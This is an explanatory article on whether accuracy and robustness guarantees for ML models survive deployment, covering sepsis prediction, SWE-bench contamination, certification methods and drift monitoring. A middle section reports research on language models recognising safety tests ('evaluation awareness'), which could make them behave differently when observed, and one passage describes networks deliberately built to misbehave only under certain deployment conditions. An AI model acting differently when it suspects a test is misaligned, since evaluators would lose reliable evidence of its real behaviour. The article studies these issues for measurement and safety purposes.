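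Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Outside evaluations of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

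*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared version 1 of the model with its 2022 successor on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Wong and colleagues suggest distribution shift as one of several reasons for its poor results in earlier studies. The model also used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already, and its developer had evaluated it against non-clinical labels. A guarantee based on such labels bounds the error in predicting those labels, not the error in predicting clinically defined sepsis, even at the hospitals that supplied the data.

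For version 2, two Epic employees told the researchers that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 in Michigan, 0.85 in Oregon, 0.90 at Emory in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Ohio. The model therefore performed almost as well at the new hospitals as the developer had reported, and at two of them it performed better. But every site had first tuned the model on its own past patients, which partly restores the condition that the data before and after installation share a distribution. Version 2 is also a different type of model, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning.

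The alarm can be more useful at one hospital than another even when its AUROC is stable. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. At those settings, only 13% of flagged visits in Michigan and 25% at Emory involved sepsis. If one hospital copied the other's setting, it would get far more false alarms or miss far more cases than it expected.

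The figures also leave out some of the patients the alarm is for. On the developer's recommendation, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alarm may also influence its own score, which is a small-scale version of performative prediction. The study's definition of sepsis requires a body-fluid culture and antibiotics, and a doctor may order both because of an alarm. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 went live, but version 1 had already been raising alarms.

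### Test problems in the training data

For language models, the first condition to fail is often that the test examples are new to the model. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The descriptions and original fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this contamination in which a GPT-5 model questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's model did so for one problem given only the problem's identification number.

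GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether they had leaked in the strongest cases. The method shows that contamination exists but doesn't measure how many points it adds to a score.

A second fault pushes scores down. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for changes it didn't ask for. These flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

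The two faults, flawed tests and contamination, also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. In such cases a correct answer is evidence of memory more than of skill. Hoeffding's margin for 500 problems is 5.5 points, but it accounts for neither fault. Flawed tests make the score measure a different loss from the one users care about, and with contamination the model is no longer independent of the test.

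Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the benchmark itself, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Developers also test language models for unsafe behaviour before release. These tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way with users. An X-ray classifier might do worse at a new hospital because the images happen to look different. Besides being affected by such differences, a language model can detect signs of a test, such as an exam-like question, and respond differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell tests from real use.

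Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 2% of all others. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests but mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 0.12% of test conversations and 1.9% of real ones. A larger test doesn't remove this bias. With a million independent test conversations, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.24% on the rate of misbehaviour. That bound is correct for test conversations, but the rate in real use is about eight times higher.

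In principle, the developer could correct for this by importance weighting. The 1% of tests that the model did not recognise would have to make up 95% of the weighted total, so 10,000 tests would carry little more information than 100. The developer would also need to know which tests the model did not recognise, and those tests would have to resemble real conversations in every other respect that affects behaviour.

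Measurements from 2026 show that the assumed recognition rates are realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

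| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% |

The last row shows why a developer can't rely on the model to mention that it has noticed a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, a language model, made such mentions about as often in most of its safety tests as on prompts from real use. But the report warns that not mentioning a test does not prove the model was unaware of it.

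Models seem to get better at recognising tests with each generation. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These scores are lower than the near-perfect results for GPT-5.2, but the two studies used different material. Li and colleagues took their examples of real use from public sources, and found that scores depended partly on which model had written the transcript. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models that are open to inspection to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

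A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unprompted, or may behave no differently if it does. There is some evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals associated with it, and safety-related behaviour changed as a result. But it is uncertain whether awareness makes models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. A model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

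More realistic tests would help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the dangers testers worry about arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to these models. The task alone could therefore give a model reasonable evidence that it is being tested, and testers have no real cases from which to draw a fair sample.

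### Accuracy that holds up anyway

Where real conversations exist, they can be adapted for testing. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take past conversations with an older model, remove the last answer and let the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of the resulting transcripts as tests, close to the rate for real use. The i.i.d. condition clearly fails here, because the conversations are old and another model wrote the earlier answers, but the forecasts were still useful. Across 60 comparisons, predicted rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

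Estimates based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. That assumption worked because many rates had hardly changed.

The conditions of a guarantee are sufficient but not necessary, so if one fails, the bound may still be true. The model may even do better than before, as on the most easily recognised ImageNet photographs. Almost no real data are i.i.d., so the lack of i.i.d. data is not enough reason by itself to reject a model.

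A shift often changes the accuracy of models more than their ranking. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, every model lost accuracy but their order barely changed. Version 2 of the sepsis model beat version 1 at all four health systems, although the performance of both varied widely. A stable ranking helps someone choose between two models, but it is less useful for estimating how often the chosen model will be wrong. The tissue images show that the ranking can also fail to hold.

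A developer who relies on such a regularity depends on conditions that nobody has fully listed, instead of the conditions of a theorem. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues shows how easy these conditions are to overlook. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, 21 times as often as they had predicted. Most of the error came from a mismatch between the simulation and the live service, and a small part came from a change in what users asked. They suspect that the software that generated the simulated answers differed from the software behind ChatGPT.

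## What does a robustness certificate take for granted?

A robustness certificate is about one input, so it stays true when the mix of patients or users changes. Its usefulness depends on which disturbances occur in practice, whether they leave the correct answer unchanged, and how the computer running the model does its arithmetic.

### Lipschitz certification

A classifier usually computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest one. Its margin over another class is the difference between the two scores. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin if moving the input by any distance r changes the margin by at most L · r. An alteration of size ε can then reduce the margin by at most Lε, so the classifier must keep its answer under all such alterations if, for every other class,

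margin > Lε.

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits gives an image a score of 5.2 for "3" and 3.7 for "8", the runner-up, and that L is 4 for every pair of classes. The margin of 1.5 exceeds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the network returns "3" for every image within a distance of 0.3. The largest radius this check can certify is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. The distance here is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values), and pixel values range from 0 to 1.

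Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) made this kind of check practical for large networks in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Once L is known, the check takes only one run of the network (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*), but L is difficult to find. The product of the layers' constants is a valid constant for the whole network. For a linear layer, the constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The product is often far too large, because the same disturbance rarely gets the maximum stretch from every layer. If L is ten times too large, every certified radius is ten times too small. Developers therefore train networks in which each layer has a constant of at most 1 and the margins are wide. Most standard layers have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues name attention layers, which are central to today's language models, as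 an exception.

If L is too small, the certificate can be false, and this can easily happen in two ways. The first is approximating the spectral norms from below, as a common algorithm does. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a sound certificate needs an approximation from above. The second is using the Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores as the constant for the margin. With Euclidean distance, the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the list does, so the radius must be divided by √2. The factor is 2 if distance means the largest change in any one pixel. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* shows that the Lipschitz constant alone cannot justify a larger radius.

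An input that fails the check may still be safe. On CIFAR-10, Murray's exact-arithmetic check certified 46.1% of the test images at a radius of 0.141. Attacks changed the network's answer within that radius for at least 33.4%, which leaves about 20% undecided. Complete verifiers, which search the whole perturbation set, can in principle decide every case. But the problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLUs, so the search can take impractically long on large ones.

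### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and asks the original classifier, called the base classifier, for its answer. The smoothed classifier returns whichever answer the base classifier is most likely to give under this noise. Suppose that answer has a probability of at least p, and p is more than one half. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

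R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean with probability 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and the cloud moves with the image. Suppose 90% of the cloud lies in the region where the base classifier answers "3". As the cloud moves, that share falls fastest if the region has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, 1.28σ from the cloud's starting centre. Even then, "3" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, so a region of any other shape also keeps the majority for at least that distance. The proof uses only p to describe the base classifier, so it has to cover this worst case, and nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

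The two methods are closely related. The paper cites a later result that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The noise level therefore sets the constant that Lipschitz certification has to calculate from the network's layers.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing many noisy copies at random and counting the answers. A lucky sample could make p look too high, so the formula needs a lower confidence bound on p instead of the measured share. If the base classifier answers "3" for 959 of 1,000 copies, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 90%, which gives the radius of 0.64. Putting the measured 95.9% into the formula would give 0.87, which the sample does not support. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same answer, p could be as low as 99.3%, so the radius is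 at most 1.23. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises this limit to 1.91.

At a confidence of 99.9% per certificate, up to ten certificates in 10,000 may be false on average. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over the base network's outputs on thousands of noisy copies of each image. If a company deploys the base network alone to avoid that computation, the certificate does not cover the deployed model.

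The table shows ImageNet results from 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies at the given radius.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. The rows come from three different classifiers, so a user can't combine the 67% in the first row with the radius of 3.0 in the last.

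### Disturbances outside the perturbation set

A certificate with a radius of 1.0 gives no guarantee for an image at a distance of 1.1. Whether real disturbances stay within the radius depends on cameras, weather and attackers, and cannot be calculated from the network.

Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how large a change looks, which makes the question harder. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Raising each value by one step out of 255 moves the photograph a distance of √150,528 / 255 = 1.52. No viewer would notice the change, but the new image is outside the certified set for a radius of 1.0. A small sticker that turns ten pixel values from black to white moves the photograph by √10 = 3.2, which is beyond every radius in the table. The certified set also contains an enormous number of images with faint noise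 patterns that no camera is likely to produce.

The smoothed classifier may well handle both the brighter photograph and the sticker correctly. But its developer would have to show this by testing or with a certificate for a different perturbation set, such as all changes in brightness up to some limit. The Wasserstein certificates for distributions depend on a choice of distance in the same way.

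### Alterations that change the correct answer

Enlarging the perturbation set may bring in inputs that have a different correct answer. Suppose a clinic diagnoses a disease whenever a blood reading is 7.0 or higher. A patient has a reading of 6.95, and a model classifies the patient as healthy with a certified radius of 0.1. The certificate then guarantees a wrong answer for every reading from 7.0 to 7.05.

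Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a published model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test digits, the model was guaranteed to return the original label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then altered digits within this limit to try to make people see a different digit.

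People changed their answer for 37% of the digits altered by a program and 88% of those altered by hand. The model's answers matched theirs on 60% of the program-altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones. The latter is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. These results are consistent with the certificate, which guarantees that the model keeps its original answer. But the 87% figure counts the model as correct on altered images that people read as another digit.

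The radius was close to a hard limit of 0.5. At that limit, a perturbation can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square, because black and white pixels can both reach the middle of the scale. The perturbation sets of a "3" and a "7" then both contain this square. A model can give the square only one label, so no model can have certificates for both digits at 0.5.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes how a classifier's robustness to small changes and its failure to notice meaningful ones can have the same cause. Its example is a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust. But it can also turn images that a person would read as different digits into the same image, so the classifier cannot tell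 them apart.

A distance measure could define the ideal perturbation set if it always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task. Given the measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough for a perfect classifier, since the nearest example to any new image would always have the right label.

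The evidence of actual harm comes from MNIST, where researchers can certify unusually large radii. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which a change with a Euclidean distance of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. That distance is more than six times the largest radius in the ImageNet table, so the sets certified at the table's radii are more likely to be too small than too large. Random noise at the same distance leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise, but any radius large enough to include all such noise would also include the pineapple.

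### Certified accuracy and the test distribution

People who report on certified models usually quote their certified accuracy, which requires a data distribution even though an individual certificate does not. Brau and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the probability that a fresh example from the data distribution is both correctly classified and robust at a given radius. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates a lower bound on this probability. Certified accuracy is one minus the average 0–1 loss, where the loss is 1 whenever the model is wrong or the check fails.

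Certified accuracy is an average over test inputs, so the earlier sections' results on such averages apply to it. If 87% of 10,000 test digits are correctly classified and certified, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true certified accuracy is at least 85.8%, provided that the test digits are i.i.d. and nobody used them to choose the model. If the distribution in use differs from the test distribution by a total variation distance of 0.05, certified accuracy can fall by up to five percentage points. At a hospital with a different scanner, the check may certify far fewer images than the developer reported, even though every certificate it issues is valid.

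The share of certified inputs is a different number that is always at least as high. Anyone can measure it without labels, because the check uses only the model's own scores. The table compares the two numbers for three of Murray's networks, before any correction for rounding. Fashion MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothes.

| Data | Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates on wrong answers |
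|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 79.5% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 22.1% |

More than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 certificates thus protect a wrong answer, and a user without the true labels cannot tell which ones.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs of robustness assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of significant digits. In the common single-precision format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 1. A network adds up millions of products, so its scores depend slightly on the number format and the order of the additions.

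Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can invalidate a certificate. Using trained networks and a complete verifier that ignored rounding in the network, they found pairs of images within the permitted distance of each other that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled such pairs out. The first image of each pair was a test image whose brightness they had adjusted so that the verifier only just accepted it. They also found that rounding errors differed between several standard software routines for running each network, so a test with one routine is weak evidence about another.

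Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness in verifiers. A verifier is theoretically sound if its claims are true of the ideal network, computed with exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its claims are true of the network as deployed on particular hardware and software. Exact calculation by the verifier guarantees only theoretical soundness. Parallel processors may even add numbers in a different order on each run, so a deployed network can give different outputs for the same input.

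To show that the difference matters, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally as mathematical functions but differently under certain deployment conditions. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. Such a network does not arise by accident, so the result mainly concerns people who receive a model from someone they don't trust. A certificate for the ideal network may give them no protection.

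Lipschitz certification might be safer, because it overestimates how quickly the margin can shrink and so leaves some room for rounding errors. Murray tested whether that room is enough, using a certifier whose own calculations were exact and formally verified. For three ordinarily trained networks he found false certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, he searched for altered images that would refute the certificate of a test image and found none.

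Murray then changed some of the networks' weights so that rounding errors grew enormously while the exact calculation, which the certifier analyses, stayed practically the same. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found an image within the radius that the running network classified differently. He found the same problem for 204 of the certified Fashion MNIST images (2.5%) and 370 of the certified CIFAR-10 images (7.9%). The search can miss cases, so there may be more.

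The certificates of the ordinary networks thus held up because their rounding errors happened to be small, a condition the certifier never checked. Murray's remedy is to check it. A larger L would not be enough, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, and no Lipschitz constant allows for that. He instead keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds two error terms:

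margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Rounding changes the margin by at most E₁ at the original input and by at most E₂ at any input in the perturbation set. The exact margin at the original input is therefore at least the computed margin minus E₁. Moving to another input in the set lowers the exact margin by at most Lε, and rounding there lowers it by at most another E₂. If the computed margin at the original input is greater than E₁ + Lε + E₂, the running network gives the same answer for every input in the set.

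This stricter check rejected all the false certificates that Murray found. It also certifies fewer inputs, as the next table shows. The last column is for developers who can run the network in higher precision before deployment and use the measurements to tighten the error terms. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes.

| Data | Certified, ignoring rounding | With Murray's check | With extra measurements |
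|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Most of the networks lose few points, but the CIFAR-10 network loses 27, of which the measurements recover about half. The error terms grow with the size of the numbers that the network processes, and a CIFAR-10 image is a long list of numbers whose total size is large compared with the certified radius. The allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 is slightly larger on average than Lε. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same design and loses only about one point.

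The new check covers only plain networks of fully connected layers whose activation functions, such as ReLUs, introduce no rounding, and it assumes standard rounding rules. Murray did not run the networks through TensorFlow, a widely used software library, because it replaces some extremely small numbers with zero, but he extends the theory to such systems in an appendix. In 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use to save memory, the check certified nothing. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the theory, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that issues the certificates.

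Rounding inside the network is less of a problem for randomised smoothing, because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds. But the theorem assumes exactly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### Random changes to a prompt

Text has no obvious counterpart to a small change in every pixel. Adding a single "not" can reverse the correct answer, while reformatting an entire prompt may leave it unchanged. Randomised smoothing can work with text, for instance by hiding random words, but it requires running the model many times for each prompt and mainly suits classification.

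Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, give a weaker guarantee, which covers random changes that leave the meaning of a prompt intact, such as different numbering, typing errors or invisible characters. The guarantee is that the model will still answer correctly with probability at least 1 − φ, where φ is the permitted failure rate. Whether the changes preserve the meaning again depends on how well they are chosen, since a typing error can turn one word into another.

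Nobody knows the exact distribution D of the changes that users will make. Zhou and colleagues therefore start from a reference distribution that they can analyse. They represent a prompt as a list of numbers inside the model, so that a change to the prompt becomes a shift in those numbers. The reference distribution makes all shifts within a chosen box equally likely. If A is the event that the model gives a wrong answer, then

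P_D(A) ≤ C · V · P_ref(A) + ε_B.

V is the volume of the box, C is an upper limit on the probability density of the real shifts inside it, and ε_B is an upper limit on the probability that a real shift falls outside it. The product C · V therefore limits how much more common any group of shifts can be in reality than under the reference distribution. It has the same role as the factor B in the bound for a new hospital, and ε_B allows for shifts that the reference distribution never produces.

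Suppose C · V is 3 and ε_B is 1%. If the model fails on 2% of reference shifts, it fails on at most 7% of real ones. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% on real shifts, the developer needs a rate of at most 3% on reference shifts. The developer can calculate the reference failure rate or estimate it by sampling, but needs data on real prompts to justify C, ε_B and the choice of box. Zhou and colleagues estimated the box from half of the altered prompts and tested the certificates on the other half. Such estimates may no longer hold if users switch to software that inserts different characters.

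The constant can also be extremely large. If the real shifts are twice as dense as the reference in each of 100 independent directions, C · V is 2¹⁰⁰, and the bound is vacuous unless the reference failure rate is almost exactly zero. For the final, linear step of a classifier, Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using only one direction for each pair of possible answers.

The theorem for margins is stricter than necessary. When φ is 10%, it certifies a prompt only if the margin is at least 1.15 times the largest change in margin that any shift in the box can cause. But any margin above this largest change rules out every failure inside the box, so the failure rate is at most ε_B, whatever the value of C.

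The experiments covered nine classification tasks and three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With φ at 10% and the less cautious of two statistical inequalities, the method certified on average 8% to 9% of examples against format changes, depending on the model, and 9% to 32% against text changes. Zhou and colleagues had noticed that random changes shift the model's internal numbers in a consistent direction. Subtracting an estimate of this shift raised the certified shares to between 17% and 56% for format and between 14% and 64% for text, but reduced average accuracy on unaltered prompts by 1% to 16%. The models answered almost all altered versions of certified prompts correctly, so the certificates were cautious in practice.

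These certificates generally require the correct answer to the original prompt, which a developer has for test examples but not for a new question from a user. To cover new questions, Zhou and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the share of test examples that are certified. This assumes that the examples are drawn i.i.d. from the distribution of questions in actual use, and that the changes to the prompts are independent of the examples. They held out 30 examples per task, which gives a margin of about 25 percentage points. For changes of format, the resulting guarantees for the uncorrected models were between 0.4% and 3.7%, which is close to vacuous.

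The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the changes. If a model fails on 10% of random variants of a prompt, an attacker who tries 20 independent variants has an 88% chance of making it fail at least once.

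## How are violations detected once a model is in use?

A guarantee that applies when a hospital installs a model can stop applying when the hospital buys a new scanner. The hospital can detect this only if the developer recorded the guarantee's assumptions and someone collects data that would look different if one of them failed.

### Writing the conditions down

In safety engineering, a system's operational design domain is the set of stated circumstances in which it is meant to work. For a self-driving car, this might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres per hour. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) reports that in 2019 eleven automotive companies made specifying and verifying this domain one of their principles for automated driving.

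The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a roadmap in 2020 that envisaged approving systems to assist people by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. It then produced two reports on neural networks with an industry partner, Daedalean, and a 2021 concept paper with its first guidance on machine learning. The main components of this work include "learning assurance" and "dataset assurance", which concern how developers train a model and the data they use. Valentin notes that researchers have used statistical learning theory to prove generalisation bounds for neural networks, but his own certification framework leaves it out and relies on a design that experts can inspect and on detecting errors while the system runs.

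A generalisation bound applies to a particular distribution of situations, but an operational design domain only defines which situations are allowed, not how often each occurs. Suppose a landing system misjudges the aircraft's position on 2% of dry approaches and 20% of rainy ones, and its domain includes both. If 5% of approaches are rainy, its risk is 2.9%. At an airport where half of them are rainy, the risk is 11%, even though every flight is within the domain. The domain can also include combinations of conditions that never occurred in the data. If a developer recorded landings at night and landings in rain but none on a rainy night, limits on each factor separately would still permit one. Operators therefore need statistical tests as well as checks that each flight is within the domain.

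### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Labels often arrive late or never, so many monitors use only inputs. A two-sample test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones and calculates how probable a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both had the same distribution. For one measurement, such as age, comparing averages or ranks may be enough. For images, a developer can train a classifier to tell old from new, as in approximating the divergence D. Suppose the developer then tests it on 500 old and 500 new images not used in training. If the distribution has not changed, the classifier does no better than chance on average. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability of 560 or more correct answers to at most e^(−7.2), or about 0.07%, so a score of 560 is strong evidence of a shift.

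A two-sample test on a model's inputs can raise an alarm when the inputs change, whether or not the model has become worse. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If more young adults come to the hospital, the test will raise an alarm, even though young adults are common in the training data and their risk is easy to predict. If a new microbe causes severe sepsis in children, the patients' ages may not change. The test is then no more likely to raise an alarm than before, even though the model is now wrong about children. This is a concept shift, and no test that uses only inputs can detect it.

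Larger batches make the first problem worse. With a million test images, an accuracy of 50.2% at telling old images from new ones is statistically significant, because guessing would do this well with a probability of at most 0.03%. A classifier could reach that accuracy on images from almost any two hospitals.

A developer who has labels from both periods can test for concept shift directly. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) tests the covariate-shift assumption this way, with a method that can use existing classifiers.

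### Tracking the risk

Repeating an ordinary test also makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs a test every week on fresh data and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could divide the 5% among all future tests, for instance by giving each test half the allowance of the one before. The tenth test would then raise an alarm only for a result with a probability below 0.005%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports a simulation in which the confidence intervals under this halving rule do not narrow as data accumulate.

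They propose a method that allows for continuous checking from the start and looks for an increase in risk instead of any change. The operator calculates an upper limit U on the old risk from held-out data, and a lower limit L_t on the new risk after t labelled cases. The alarm sounds when

L_t > U + tolerance.

L_t comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a stated probability. If U and the whole sequence each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method requires bounded losses and an i.i.d. sample of old cases. The new cases must be independent, but their distribution may drift.

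The tolerance lets the operator ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on digits that were blurred, covered with zigzags or moved sideways. Only the sideways movement consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten percentage points, although a person would probably find it the least disturbing change. They also tested sets of labels meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. Of three levels of fog added to photographs, only the thickest consistently lowered that rate by more than five percentage points. A two-sample test could have raised an alarm for any of these changes.

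Under drift, the alarm depends on the average risk since monitoring began, so a late increase can take a long time to detect. Suppose the risk is 5% for the first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of five points, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach the 10% limit. An operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any test does, but this weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. With δ = 5%, this guarantees only 20 cases, so a hospital that wants to guarantee an average of 20,000 has to set δ to 0.005%.

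### Betting against a hypothesis

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do not require independent cases. Their hypothesis is that the expected loss of each case, given everything that happened before, is at most some limit ε. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the hypothesis is false. After each case with loss z, the operator multiplies the stake by

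1 + λ(z − ε).

λ sets the size of the bet and may depend on earlier cases but not on the current one. If the hypothesis is true, the expected factor is at most 1, so the operator can't expect to make money.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms. If a stake starts at 1, never becomes negative and is not expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, where α is the false-alarm probability the operator accepts. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. The inequality holds because no stopping rule can raise the expected stake above 1 in a game that does not favour the player. If the operator stops betting when the stake reaches 20, and this happens with probability q, the expected stake is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. This bound holds however long the betting continues, so the operator can check after every case for years without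 raising the probability of a false alarm above 5%.

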